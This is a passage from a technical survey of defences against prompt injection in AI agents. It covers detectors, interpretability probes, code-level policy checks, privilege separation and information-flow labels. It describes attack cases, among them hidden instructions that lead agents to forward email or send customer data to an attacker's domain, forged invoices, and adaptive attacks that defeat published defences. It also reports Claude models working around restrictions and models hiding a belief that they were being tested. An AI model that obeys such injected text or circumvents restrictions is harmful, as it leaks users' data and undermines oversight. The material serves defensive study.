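The 1.00% is uncertain. MPBench contains 2,997 harmless examples, but every false positive rate in these tests is a multiple of one in 300, which suggests that the researchers used only 300 of them. PromptArmor would then have raised three false alarms, and its true rate could plausibly be from about 0.2% to 2.9%, or about 20 to 290 false alarms in the example.

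The harm false alarms do depends on how the system responds to them. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) describes systems in which a fast filter screens every tool result and passes suspicious ones to a slower check, such as a second language model, which takes around a second per item. In the example, the slower check would examine 107 items instead of 10,000, a useful saving. If each alarm instead stopped the agent or required a person's attention, the 100 false alarms could make the detector unusable. The slower check can't catch the three poisoned items that the filter missed, because it never receives them.

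### Watching what the agent does

A detector can monitor an agent's actions instead of the incoming text. *DriftNet* (2026) describes a detector that reads only the log of those actions. It doesn't need access to the model's internals, so it can also monitor agents built on closed commercial models. It has a separate category for failed injections, since an agent may encounter an attack without following the injected instructions. Tool calls blocked by a policy check can also serve as warnings.

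The same action can be right in one task and wrong in another. For example, a user may well want the agent to email an outside address. Some detectors therefore compare each action with the user's request, while others run the agent again with the request hidden. If the agent proposes the same action without knowing what the user wanted, something in the outside text probably caused it.

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared several such detectors on AgentDojo. MELON, which hides the request, kept the average attack success rate below 2% with each of three models, but the agents completed only 28% to 41% of the users' tasks under attack, fewer than without a defence. A text classifier did worse, intervening in more than 60% of harmless tasks. With GPT-4o, it reduced the share of harmless tasks completed from 78.35% to 41.24%.

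### AgentSentry: removing the suspected cause

AgentSentry, which Zhang and colleagues published in February 2026, tests whether a proposed action depends on a suspicious passage. It removes the passage and checks whether the model still proposes the action. It does this each time a tool returns a result:

1. It saves the agent's state after the result has entered the context but before the next action runs.
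2. It replaces the user's request with a fixed question about whether any outside content is trying to control the agent. The model quotes any such passages and gives the action they would lead to.
3. Ordinary code removes the quoted passages and leaves the rest of the text unchanged.
4. The model runs again on the cleaned text, once with the user's request and once with the fixed question. None of the actions proposed in these reruns takes effect.
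5. AgentSentry compares the proposals. Two actions match only if they use the same tools with the same arguments, apart from trivial differences in format.

Let a be the action the agent was about to take, and b the action that the fixed question revealed. AgentSentry calculates two scores:

S_L = p(a | request, original text) − p(a | request, cleaned text)

S_M = p(b | question, original text) − p(b | question, cleaned text)

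Here p is the share of runs in which the model proposes that action. The tests used one run per condition, so a score of 1 meant that the model proposed the action with the passages but not without them. AgentSentry raises an alarm if both scores are positive, if the scores shift towards outside control over three successive tool results, or if the agent proposes an action that the fixed question revealed earlier.

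In one test, a user asked an agent to schedule a lunch, and a calendar entry contained a hostile instruction to forward the user's unread email. The agent first proposed looking up a contact and creating the event. It still proposed both actions when the hostile instruction was removed, so AgentSentry allowed them. The agent then proposed reading the unread email, but did not propose this when the instruction was removed. AgentSentry blocked the action and continued from the cleaned text, and the agent finished scheduling the lunch.

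Zhang and colleagues tested each of three models on 949 attacked tasks and 97 harmless ones. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the injected goal. The percentages in the table are averages over three families of attack.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, AgentSentry | User's task completed under attack, no defence | User's task completed under attack, AgentSentry | Harmless tasks with an intervention |
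|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.17% | 0% | 50.40% | 74.13% | 2 of 97 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 38.93% | 0% | 40.18% | 71.69% | 5 of 97 |
| Qwen3-Max | 33.22% | 0% | 57.73% | 82.49% | 4 of 97 |

After zero successes in 949 attempts, the true success rate of similar attacks could still be as high as 0.39%, according to the researchers' 95% confidence intervals. The false positive rates of 2.06% to 5.15% are less certain because they are based on few harmless tasks, and the interval for GPT-3.5-turbo extends to 11.62%. All three models are also well behind the leading models of late 2026.

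Continuing from the cleaned text lets the agent finish many more tasks than stopping at each alarm. On 560 office tasks, both approaches blocked every attack, but the agent completed 92.32% of the users' tasks with the full system and only 55.36% with the version that stopped. Continuing also reduces the harm from false alarms, since the agent loses some text and tries again instead of abandoning the task.

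The method still depends on the model to find the hostile passage. When the researchers replaced the fixed question with weaker changes to the prompt, about 20% of attacks succeeded, nearly as many as when the system removed no passages.

Longer tasks were also harder. In 96 attacked tasks, the hostile content took effect after a delay, passed through memory or was spread across several sources. Eleven attacks succeeded, and AgentSentry intervened in 9 of 96 matching harmless tasks. In 48 of the 96 attacks, the recipient of a message stayed the same but the agent was made to include material it should not have collected. AgentSentry missed 7 of these 48, and it missed 43 without its check for shifts over several tool results.

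Zhang and colleagues also designed attacks against AgentSentry's mechanism. Of the 19 that worked on an undefended agent, two got past AgentSentry. Both supplied a false recipient as ordinary data. AgentSentry looks for passages that try to control the agent, so it can miss a false detail that contains no instruction.

In a separate study with OpenClaw, AgentSentry raised alarms in 113 of 120 attacked tasks and 2 of 60 harmless ones.

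With Qwen3-Max, the extra runs raised the average time for a harmless task from 17.09 to 37.95 seconds, token use from 4,654 to 11,698, and model calls from 4.49 to 8.04. If attacks are rare, almost all of this extra time and computation goes to tasks that were never in danger.

### ARGUS: tracing the evidence for an action

Some tasks require information that isn't in the user's request. An agent asked to pay the latest electricity bill has to read the amount and account number from the bill. If an attacker adds a note to the bill requesting a second payment, a rule that allows only payment tools won't stop it, because the agent needs those tools to pay the bill. *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector designed for this situation.

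ARGUS, published in May 2026, records how each piece of text led to each action in what its developers call an influence-provenance graph. The nodes are texts and actions, and each arrow shows that one influenced another. It works as follows:

1. At the start, the graph contains the system message and the user's request, both of which ARGUS treats as benign. ARGUS also derives three limits on the task from the request.
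2. When the agent reads something, a model divides the text into passages and labels each one benign or anomalous. If it is unsure, it follows the graph back to see whether earlier benign text supports the passage.
3. When the agent proposes an action that would change something, a model traces each argument, such as an account number, to the passages that support it. ARGUS treats an argument with no support as suspicious.
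4. If any argument depends on an anomalous passage, a further check determines whether the benign passages alone would justify it.
5. A final check compares the whole action with the limits from the first step. ARGUS then runs the action, or blocks it and tells the agent what to verify before trying again.

Anomalous passages stay in the context, where the agent can read them but can't use them as the only evidence for an action. Deleting them all made the agent less useful in early experiments. In the electricity example, the bill would support the real payment's amount and account, but no benign passage would support the second payment.

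Weng and colleagues tested ARGUS on AgentLure, a benchmark they built from 40 tasks of this kind. Each task appears with eight types of attack, for 320 attacked cases. An attack succeeds if it achieves the goal set for that case. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, ARGUS reduced the attack success rate from 28.8% to 3.8%. MELON had a lower rate of 1.6%, but it blocked at least one action in 35.0% of the harmless cases, compared with 7.5% for ARGUS.

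ARGUS used 1.24 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, much less overhead than AgentSentry's, though the tasks and models differed. The share of harmless tasks completed fell from 92.5% to 87.5% with ARGUS, a difference of two tasks out of 40, which may be partly chance. ARGUS stopped most of the attacks, but it didn't help the agent complete more of the users' tasks under attack. The agent completed 34.1% of them with ARGUS and 38.4% without it.

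Removing ARGUS's labelling of passages weakened it the most, raising the attack success rate to 25.0%, close to the rate with no defence. Removing any one of the other checks raised it to between 7.5% and 11.2%. The graph supports the decisions, but much of the protection comes from a model judging whether text looks wrong. So ARGUS is still a detector that can make mistakes, even though it blocks actions as a policy check would.

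The four people who built the benchmark then rewrote their attacks with full knowledge of ARGUS, including its prompts and its reasons for blocking the earlier versions. The attack success rate rose only to 5.9%. However, they tried each final rewrite only once, and a determined attacker could keep trying. The largest increase, from 2.5% to 15.0%, was for messages in which one agent hands work to another. Such messages normally contain claims about what someone has already approved, so a false claim stands out less.

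Weng and colleagues also describe a forged invoice that defeats ARGUS. The attacker's account number is the only one available and fits the user's request to pay, so every step from the invoice to the payment is consistent. AgentSentry failed on the same kind of attack, and detectors that screen incoming text fail on it too. Tracing an action to a document shows what the agent relied on, but not whether the document is genuine. Weng and colleagues suggest adding signed records and checks on who issued them.

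Both systems faced some attacks designed to evade them, but the results of such tests depend heavily on how hard the attacker tries. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues defeated 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection by adapting their attacks to each one. The original papers for most of those defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

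### Monitors of internal activity

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. A linear probe is a small classifier that reads them. It calculates

z = w · h + b

where h is a hidden state, and w and b are values that the probe learns from labelled examples. A high z means that the probe judges an injection likely. This takes very little computation, because the model produces the hidden states anyway. Kale and Vishwanath report that Anthropic runs such probes on tool results in many of its products.

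In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on eight open-weight models, including the very large Kimi-K3, to detect whether the latest tool result contained an injection, whether or not the model obeyed it. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a random attacked case gets a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The best probe for each model scored at least 0.934 on attacks, tasks and system messages absent from its training data.

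The probes still detected injections that the researchers had rewritten until the attacks succeeded, scoring 0.999 and 0.992 on two models. Dong and colleagues call this a "knowledge–action gap", meaning that a model's hidden states can indicate an injection even when the model follows it.

They used the gap to build a defence that inserts a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning when the probe's score is high. On difficult AgentDojo settings, this reduced the attack success rate from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to 0.0% for Qwen3.5-27B. A probe on Qwen3-8B also worked on records of other models' activity, so a small open model might be able to monitor a closed one.

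A high AUROC can be misleading, though. Kale and Vishwanath found that a classifier could score between 0.91 and 0.98 on the standard test without any data from the model, using only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the prompt and tool results. AgentDojo places its injections at predictable points, and they usually make the text longer. Testing on new attacks doesn't expose this shortcut if the same pattern appears in both the training and test data.

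Kale and Vishwanath therefore compared each attack with three harmless cases at the same point in the same task. The first left out the injection. The second kept the injection's formatting but contained a harmless notice. The third contained an ordinary instruction to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. The researchers then trained new probes with examples of the first two kinds. The table gives the median results for six open models.

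| Applications and probe | No injection, flagged | Harmless notice, flagged | Harmless instruction, flagged | Successful attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training, standard probe | 80% | 98% | 90% | 79% |
| Seen in training, new probe | 17% | 11% | 33% | 95% |
| New applications, standard probe | 70% | 94% | 82% | 80% |
| New applications, new probe | 6% | 10% | 15% | 82% |

The first three columns use the probes' default threshold. The last column covers attacks that had fooled the agent and uses a threshold that flags 1% of normal tool results in the training applications.

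Better training examples removed most of the false alarms, but the remaining rates are too high for a detector that blocks work by itself. These harmless cases are deliberately difficult, so the rates would be lower on everyday text. The new probe also flagged only 58% of attacks without special formatting in new applications, compared with 95% for the standard probe. Kale and Vishwanath did not test attacks designed to make the hidden states look harmless.

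Internal monitors may also help with failures that involve no attacker. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, now concentrates on present-day safety. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so a monitor that reads only their text may miss the cause of a bad action. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey argues that this trend makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read internal activity directly.

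Anthropic is also developing tools that translate internal activity into readable text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trained one model to describe a hidden state in words and another to reconstruct the state from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee a faithful description, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

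## Checking every action in code before it runs

A policy check tests whether the rules allow a proposed action, whatever led the model to propose it. This is a narrower task than recognising an attack, which an attacker can keep rewording until it gets past a detector. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly gives the example of a payment. A program can always check whether the amount exceeds a fixed limit, whatever form the malicious instruction takes.

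### The argument and what it assumes

The argument for letting the model only propose actions, while ordinary code decides which ones run, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An attack or an ordinary mistake can lead a model to propose a harmful action.
2. Damage requires an executed action.
3. Code outside the model can test every action before it runs.
4. The rules therefore limit the damage that a misled model can do.

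The premise about models is only that some harmful proposals will occur, however rarely. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, defends it in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by comparing the two attacks. In SQL injection, someone types database commands into a form on a website, and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this by sending commands and user data to the database separately, but they can't separate instructions from data in a language model. He advises developers to plan for the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

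Rare failures add up over a long task. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a model follows a rule on 99% of its calls and that the calls are independent. The probability that it follows the rule on all of 100 calls is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366

or about 37%. Raising the rate to 99.9% per call brings the probability to about 90%. Real failures are not independent, since one false entry in memory can cause several, and an attacker who can retry needs only one success. Code that enforces the rule correctly gives the same answer on the hundredth call as on the first.

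The claim that damage requires an executed action holds only if "action" includes saving a note to memory and opening a web page, which can leak data. Even under that broad definition, an agent can still do harm through words alone, such as a false claim in the office example's summary.

Checking every action works only if no action can bypass the check. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is difficult for agents. On an ordinary computer, almost any program that reads a stored file has to make the same request to the operating system, so one check covers nearly all of them. An agent may read the file with a file tool or with any of several typed commands, and a check on the file tool misses those commands. A malicious add-on could also replace a trusted program with its own version, so that an approved call runs the wrong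 code.

The conclusion is weaker than it may sound. Let P be the set of actions that the rules allow, and E the set of actions that run. A complete check guarantees

E ⊆ P

but it doesn't determine which allowed actions the model chooses or in what order. The worst case is the most harmful series of actions within P. If the rules let the agent email any address, they give no protection against the theft in the office example.

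Rules can also become wrong without anyone changing them. In September 2025, researchers at the security company Noma disclosed an attack called ForcedLeak on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. According to O'Reilly, they hid instructions in a web form for sales enquiries. When an employee later asked the agent to process the enquiry, it sent customer data to a domain on Salesforce's list of trusted addresses. The domain's registration had expired, and the researchers had bought it for about five dollars. Because the domain was still on the list, the transfer passed every security control as legitimate.

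### Following one call through the check

O'Reilly gives the example of an agent that handles a company's purchasing. A policy file, which the model can't change, sets the limits for approving invoices. The vendor must be in the company's approved registry, a person must confirm any amount above $10,000, and the agent may never approve more than $50,000. A call then passes through these stages:

1. **Proposal.** The model writes a call to the approval tool, naming the vendor Acme and an amount of $1,200,000.
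2. **Parsing.** The application extracts the tool's name and its arguments, and can reject the call if, for example, the amount isn't a number.
3. **Rule check.** Code compares the vendor and amount with the policy.
4. **Execution or refusal.** The amount exceeds $50,000, so the code discards the call and notifies a person. The payment system never receives a request.
5. **Logging.** The application records the proposed call, the decision and the rule behind it.

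Under the same policy, an invoice for $1,200 from an approved vendor would go through at once, and one for $20,000 would wait for a person to approve it.

The parsing stage works only because the model proposes a structured call. If it output "please approve the Acme invoice" instead, the application would need another model to interpret this, and that model could also make mistakes or be manipulated by an injection. For the same reason, O'Reilly's article argues against using a second model to judge whether an action looks dangerous.

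Some information reaches the agent only as ordinary language, such as an email asking the company to pay a supplier's outstanding balance. The model can extract an amount from the email, but the code should compare it with the balance in the company's own records. Other decisions, such as whether an email is a scam, require judgement and can't be reduced to a rule. For these, O'Reilly's article recommends limiting the consequences of a wrong answer, for example by making the action reversible.

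This policy would still allow payment of a forged $9,000 invoice in the name of an approved vendor. It would also allow ten such payments unless it limited their number or total amount.

### Refusals as evidence of failure

A properly working agent should rarely propose a forbidden action, so each refusal is worth investigating. An attacker may have injected an instruction, the model may have misread the request, or the rule may be too strict for legitimate work. Investigators can't tell which from the refusal alone, but they may be able to if the log includes what the agent had just read.

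David C points out that attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, so failed calls can expose it early. For example, an agent might try three times in a week to email the same unknown address, each time just after reading a message from the same sender, and the check blocks every attempt. A person who sees the three blocked calls together has good evidence of an attack, even if a text detector flagged none of the messages.

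Calls that the rules allow can still be suspicious. The developer Will Velida's *Preventing Tool Misuse in AI Agents* quotes OWASP's list of agent risks, which recommends watching for abnormal rates of tool use and unusual combinations, such as a database query followed by a transfer to an outside party. Deciding what is unusual is a form of detection, so it produces misses and false alarms.

A check's design affects how much evidence it leaves. Velida built an agent that answers questions about his own health data using 12 read-only tools. If the agent requests activity records covering more than 365 days, the tool returns an error. If it requests too many records per page, the tool silently reduces the number to 50. Both limits protect the data, but the second returns no error that someone could notice.

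Velida's log also records which tools the agent called but not the arguments. He notes that recording the arguments would expose suspicious patterns, such as repeated requests for the longest permitted period. It could also put private health information in the log.

An agent may keep trying after a refusal. The Claude models in Anthropic's October 2026 report sometimes worked around restrictions to finish a task. An agent that tries a different tool for the same purpose after a refusal deserves more attention than a single refused call, and its second attempt may reveal a route that the rules don't cover.

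### Workflows with a fixed order

A policy check lets the model choose its next step, then allows or refuses that step. Developers can restrict the model further by writing the order of the steps in code. The model still talks to the user, but it can't skip or reorder steps.

Salesforce describes a version of Agentforce, generally available since February 2026, that works this way. In the previous version, the model made every decision as it went along, so identical requests could lead to different steps. Developers now write both fixed logic and model instructions in the same script. The platform runs the fixed logic as code and calls the model only where the script has instructions for it.

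Salesforce illustrates the design with a bank transfer. The script keeps a variable that starts as false and records whether the transfer has passed all its checks.

1. The agent collects the source account, the destination account and the amount. Code confirms that all three are present and that the amount is above zero.
2. Code compares the amount with the transfer limit.
3. Code fetches the account balance and confirms that it covers the amount.
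4. Once every check has passed, the variable becomes true and the transfer tool appears in the model's list of tools.
5. When the model calls the tool, the accounts and amount come from the stored values, so the model has no chance to alter them.

The model has no transfer tool to call until the fourth step, however persuasive the conversation has been. A fixed order also prevents mistakes that checking each call separately could miss, such as editing a file before making the backup copy. But the checks in the example don't confirm that the destination account belongs to the right person, so a user with a forged invoice could still send money to a thief.

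The guarantees depend on details of the script. Agentforce lets developers place checks in a block that runs after the model has responded. If a developer has allowed an action's output to be shown to the user, and the model selects it for display, the platform leaves the loop immediately and skips that block. Salesforce documents this behaviour and advises developers to move essential checks to the start of the next stage.

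Developers can also weaken the protection by letting the model set the variable that makes a tool available, because access then depends on the model's judgement again. The tool stays available after use unless the script withdraws it, so the model could keep calling it, which in this example might mean paying twice.

Salesforce is describing its own product and gives no measurements of how often agents fail with or without the fixed steps. The design suits tasks whose steps the developer knows in advance. For open-ended customer support, Salesforce recommends leaving more decisions to the model.

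### Privilege separation

The idea of separating the decision-maker from the power to act is much older than AI agents. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out principles for protecting information in computer systems, including least privilege and complete mediation (checking every access).

OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, became a well-known application of these ideas. In 2003 Niels Provos, Markus Friedl and Peter Honeyman described how to split it into two parts. One part handles data arriving from the network and has few rights. When it needs to do something that requires more rights, it sends a request to the other part, a small privileged program called the monitor. An attacker who takes over the exposed part gains only the ability to make requests, which the monitor can refuse.

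Pirch and colleagues apply the same reasoning to agents. They compare the model to an untrusted user, the software that runs the agent to an operating system's kernel, and tools to the system calls that programs make to the kernel. A good operating system protects its files even if someone tricks a user into running a malicious program. Likewise, the software that runs the agent should enforce its rules even when an attacker controls the model.

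Many agents don't yet have this separation. Pirch and colleagues examined four popular open-source agents: OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. In all four, the code that controls access to files runs with the same privileges as the code that processes incoming text, so a flaw in one can expose the other. IronClaw runs tools inside a restricted environment (a sandbox), but only when it calls them directly, not through an MCP server. NemoClaw runs the whole agent in a sandbox and was the only one of the four to filter all its network traffic.

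The comparison with operating systems is limited because an operating system mainly checks whether an account has permission to do something, and an agent that sends a private email to the wrong person does have permission to send email. David C describes this as a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with few rights gets a more privileged program to act for them. Rules for agents therefore have to cover the details of a call as well as the right to make it.

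David C also recommends a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A stranger has no right to use the company's payment system, so an agent reading a stranger's email shouldn't have that right either. Applied strictly, the rule would also stop the agent in the office example from doing its job, because it has to read outside emails and then write to the manager.

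### Parallax

Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, presents one of the most complete designs of this kind. Joel Fokou, an independent researcher, published it in April 2026 with a working open-source agent. The design has four principles:

- **Cognitive-executive separation.** The part of the system that reasons can't act, and the part that acts can't reason.
- **Adversarial validation with graduated determinism.** An independent component checks every action, using fixed rules where possible and less predictable methods for harder cases.
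- **Information flow control.** Data carries labels that show how sensitive it is.
- **Reversible execution.** The system saves a copy of whatever a destructive action would change, so that the user can restore it.

In Fokou's agent, the model runs in a process with no access to the computer's files. That process can contact only the model provider and a second process, the engine, which checks and executes the model's proposals. Each time the agent starts, the first process tests this separation by attempting several forbidden actions, such as reading a file. If any attempt succeeds, startup stops. The engine also keeps a log in which each entry depends mathematically on the one before, so later tampering is evident.

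The checking component has four tiers. The first applies written rules that allow or refuse an action based on its type and the files involved. The second uses a trained classifier and 37 rules that look for dangerous patterns, and either can block an action. Harder cases go to a separate language model, which receives the proposed action but not the conversation or the user's request. As a last resort, the system asks a person and refuses the action if nobody answers within five minutes. It also refuses the action if an error occurs at any tier.

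Fokou wrote 280 harmful test cases and 50 legitimate ones. He first gave harmful requests to three models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, but the models refused every request, so the checks went untested. He then bypassed the model and sent tool calls straight to the engine, as if an attacker had complete control of the agent.

With default settings, the system blocked 277 of the 280 harmful actions (98.9%) and none of the 50 legitimate ones. The maximum-security setting blocked all 280 harmful actions but also 18 of the legitimate ones (36%). The two settings are meant to differ only in how they use the classifier. By default, seven types of action, including writing files and sending email, skip the classifier and go to the separate language model.

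The table shows which tier was responsible. The first column of figures accounts for all 280 harmful actions, so it appears to describe the maximum-security setting.

| Tier | Harmful actions blocked | Legitimate actions blocked, maximum security |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | 43 | 0 |
| Pattern rules and classifier | 163 | 14 |
| Separate language model | 73 | 4 |
| Person | 1 | 0 |

Written rules accounted for only 15% of the blocks. Fokou also counts the next tier, which uses a classifier, as deterministic, and this brings the share to 74%. The classifier does give the same output for the same input, but it is still a detector. It was trained on examples of injected text, and it caused all 14 of that tier's false alarms when it misclassified ordinary files and emails as attacks. Parallax is therefore good evidence for checking actions outside the model, but much weaker evidence that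 fixed rules are enough.

The separate language model approved all three attacks that succeeded under the default settings. They were the deletion of a temporary file, a message to a plausible-looking web address and a command that displays the computer's settings, which can include passwords. Fokou withholds the conversation from this model so that an attacker can't use it to influence the verdict. But without the conversation, the model can't determine whether the user wanted the action.

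The block rates are also weak evidence of how well the system would stop attacks that Fokou didn't anticipate. Early tests exposed gaps in the rules, such as missing protection for files containing passwords. He filled the gaps, added 17 patterns and then reported results for the improved version, apparently on the same cases. Nobody tried to adapt attacks to the finished system. The system raised no false alarms in 50 legitimate actions, but with a sample that small, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%.

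Because the tests bypassed the model, they don't show how many tasks an agent would finish with Parallax or what it would do after a refusal. They also didn't cover one of Parallax's protections, which gives the model only the tools it has requested for the current task.

Fokou also acknowledges that the system checks the command that starts a program but not what the program does. A compromised agent that can run code could therefore save a harmful program as an ordinary file and run it with an ordinary command. Restoring a copy saved beforehand can't undo effects outside the computer, such as a sent email.

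### A filter that leaked no secrets

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) compares nine defences and seems to offer stronger support for putting the check in code. The researchers placed three secrets, including a database access code, in a chatbot's system message. An automated attacker then tried to extract them, sending ten messages per round and learning from the replies. The attacker and the chatbot both used Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters turned off.

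Each reply received a score from 0 to 1, with 0.30 for each secret it contained and smaller amounts for other parts of the system message. The table shows when a reply under each defence first reached 0.9, the score for leaking all three secrets, in campaigns of up to 500 rounds.

| Defence | First score of 0.9 or more |
|---|---|
| None | By round 9 |
| Screening messages with patterns and a model | Round 39 |
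| Security instructions in the system message | Round 49 |
| Tags around the user's text | Round 84 |
| Priority levels for instructions | Round 247 |
| Security instructions at both ends of the prompt | Round 277 |
| All defences except the output filter | Never (highest score 0.10) |
| Output filter | Never (no leaks) |
| All defences together | Never (no leaks) |

The output filter is ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the system message. Deep and colleagues repeated the two tests that included it and report no leaks in 15,000 attacks. They conclude that application code has to enforce security, because the model under attack can't be trusted to do so.

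The score of zero is not very surprising, because the filter searches replies for exact pieces of the system message and the scoring also searches for exact matches. A reply that encoded a secret, or spelled it out one letter at a time, could pass the filter and still score zero. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both methods miss such leaks. The score shows that the filter worked as designed, but information could still have escaped.

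All the other defences combined also did better than the paper's conclusion suggests. They leaked something in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but a score of 0.10 is too low for even one complete secret to have leaked. Most of the authors work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper recommends the company's tools.

The result also doesn't transfer directly to tool calls. The filter looked for a short list of exact strings that no legitimate reply needed to contain. There is no such list for harmful tool calls, and an email that steals data can look the same as one the user requested. The tests also covered only attacks that a user typed directly, one message at a time, not instructions hidden in a web page or tool result.

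A defence in code also needs a fixed target, which the output filter had. The screening of incoming messages included fixed patterns in code, but it was the first defence to fail because attackers can phrase a request in endless ways. Among rules for tool calls, a payment limit or a list of approved recipients comes closest to having a fixed target, and a rule against "suspicious" actions is furthest from having one.

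### Advice from OWASP and the Frontier Model Forum

Industry guidance now recommends checking actions outside the model. OWASP (2025) released its list of the top ten risks for agents in December, with input from more than 100 researchers and practitioners. The review board included people from the US standards agency NIST and the European Commission.

The advice Velida quotes on tool misuse is to treat the model's output as untrusted and check each call before it runs. The check should cover the call's arguments and how often the agent uses the tool. The advice also includes least privilege, so an agent that summarises emails shouldn't be able to send or delete them. Velida's own agent runs its checks inside each tool, but he considers one central check more robust because it doesn't rely on every tool's developer remembering to add the right code.

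OWASP also promotes "least agency", which TechRepublic describes as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, limited tasks. This goes further than least privilege. For example, an agent might have permission to read a database but still need a person's instruction before starting a search.

John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the OWASP list, warns that an agent can do harm without breaking any rule. His slides *Agentic Security* (2026) describe an agent asked to clean up old items and provide a summary. An attacker tricks it into treating current records as old. The agent deletes them and emails the summary outside the company, using only tools and permissions it is meant to have.

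*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (June 2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, advises against relying on detection alone. It recommends fixed limits on tools and actions, placed where nothing in the model's context can override them. The software around the model is a natural place for these limits and for logging, because the agent's actions pass through it.

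The Frontier Model Forum suggests combining fixed rules with classifiers, because rules strict enough to be safe on their own may make an agent much less useful. One of its open questions is how to change an agent's permissions during a task. Granting each permission only when the agent needs it, and withdrawing it straight afterwards, would reduce the possible damage but be inconvenient for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar every day from the user's inbox.

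## Tracking where data came from and who may see it

A program can enforce a payment limit by reading the amount in the proposed call. Preventing leaks is harder, because the same email can be harmless or a serious breach depending on where its contents came from.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with the unanswered emails in an inbox. One, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't allowed to know them yet. The agent reads both emails and could easily mention the figures in its reply to Marco.

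Code that checks only the proposed call has Marco's address, which is legitimate, and the text of the reply. It has no record that the figures came from an email that Priya sent only to Alex, so it can't determine who may read them. Banning all email to Marco would stop the leak, but it would also stop every harmless reply to him.

Information-flow control makes that history available to the policy check. It has three steps:

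1. Software attaches a label to each piece of data that the agent reads. The label records whether the source is trusted and who may read the data.
2. When the agent produces something new from several pieces of data, the software combines their labels.
3. Before each tool call, the policy check compares the labels with fixed rules.

The method predates AI agents. Dorothy Denning published the mathematics of combining labels in 1976. *SPA* (2026), a paper on agents that work across many requests, traces the two parts of the label to two classical security models. Bell–LaPadula keeps sensitive data from people who aren't authorised to receive it, and Biba keeps untrustworthy data from influencing actions that need trustworthy inputs.

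### How labels combine

The best-documented version for agents is FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft in 2025. Its labels have an integrity part, which is T for trusted or U for untrusted, and a confidentiality part, which can be a set of permitted readers. If the agent derives z from x and y, the label of z is

ℓ_z = ℓ_x ⊔ ℓ_y

The symbol ⊔, called the join, keeps the restrictions of both labels. For integrity,

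T ⊔ U = U

because an attacker who wrote part of the input may have influenced the result. For readers,

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

Person A has no right to read y and person D has no right to read x, so neither should receive a text that may draw on both.

In Alex's case, the permitted readers are {Alex, Priya} for Priya's email and {Alex, Marco} for Marco's. Only Alex may read anything the agent writes after reading both, so the agent can't send it to Marco without approval. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, the combined set would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could send him the reply.

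In ordinary software, a program can often trace which inputs went into a result. Nobody can yet do this precisely for a language model, so FIDES gives the model's output the combined label of everything in the context. This is safe but coarse. A reply to Marco containing only "thanks" would have the same label as one containing the sales figures.

Labels therefore become more restrictive as an agent reads more. In the extreme case, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls label explosion, every piece of data ends up with every restriction, so the labels no longer distinguish anything. One proposed remedy is to find the messages that influenced an answer and regenerate the answer from those alone. Costa and colleagues didn't use this remedy, but they note that their framework could accommodate it.

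### Two rules for tool calls

FIDES has two main policies. Let i be the integrity label of the model's decision to make a call, which depends on everything the model had read by then. Let S be the set of people who may read the data in the call, and R the set of people who would receive it.

- **Trusted action:** the decision must come from a trusted context, so i = T.
- **Permitted flow:** every recipient must be allowed to read the data, so R ⊆ S.

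In their tests, Costa and colleagues required a trusted action for payments, password changes and deletions. For most tools that send or share information, such as email, either condition was enough:

i = T or R ⊆ S

Allowing an action that meets either condition lets users share their own data. Someone may want to send a private document to a person who couldn't read it before, and a request made in a trusted context is good evidence that the sharing is intentional. An injected instruction can't use this exception, because the context becomes untrusted once the agent reads it. Only adding people to a calendar event had to meet both conditions.

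Tracking both where data came from and who may see it prevents the kind of theft that Willison's lethal trifecta describes. Microsoft gives the example of a coding assistant that can read a company's private code. A stranger posts a problem report on a public project page, asking for information from the private code to be added as a comment. Once the agent has read both the report and the code, its context is untrusted and private, which are two parts of the trifecta, so the policy blocks the third by refusing any public post. An agent that had read only public material could still post its comment.

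### The office example under both policies

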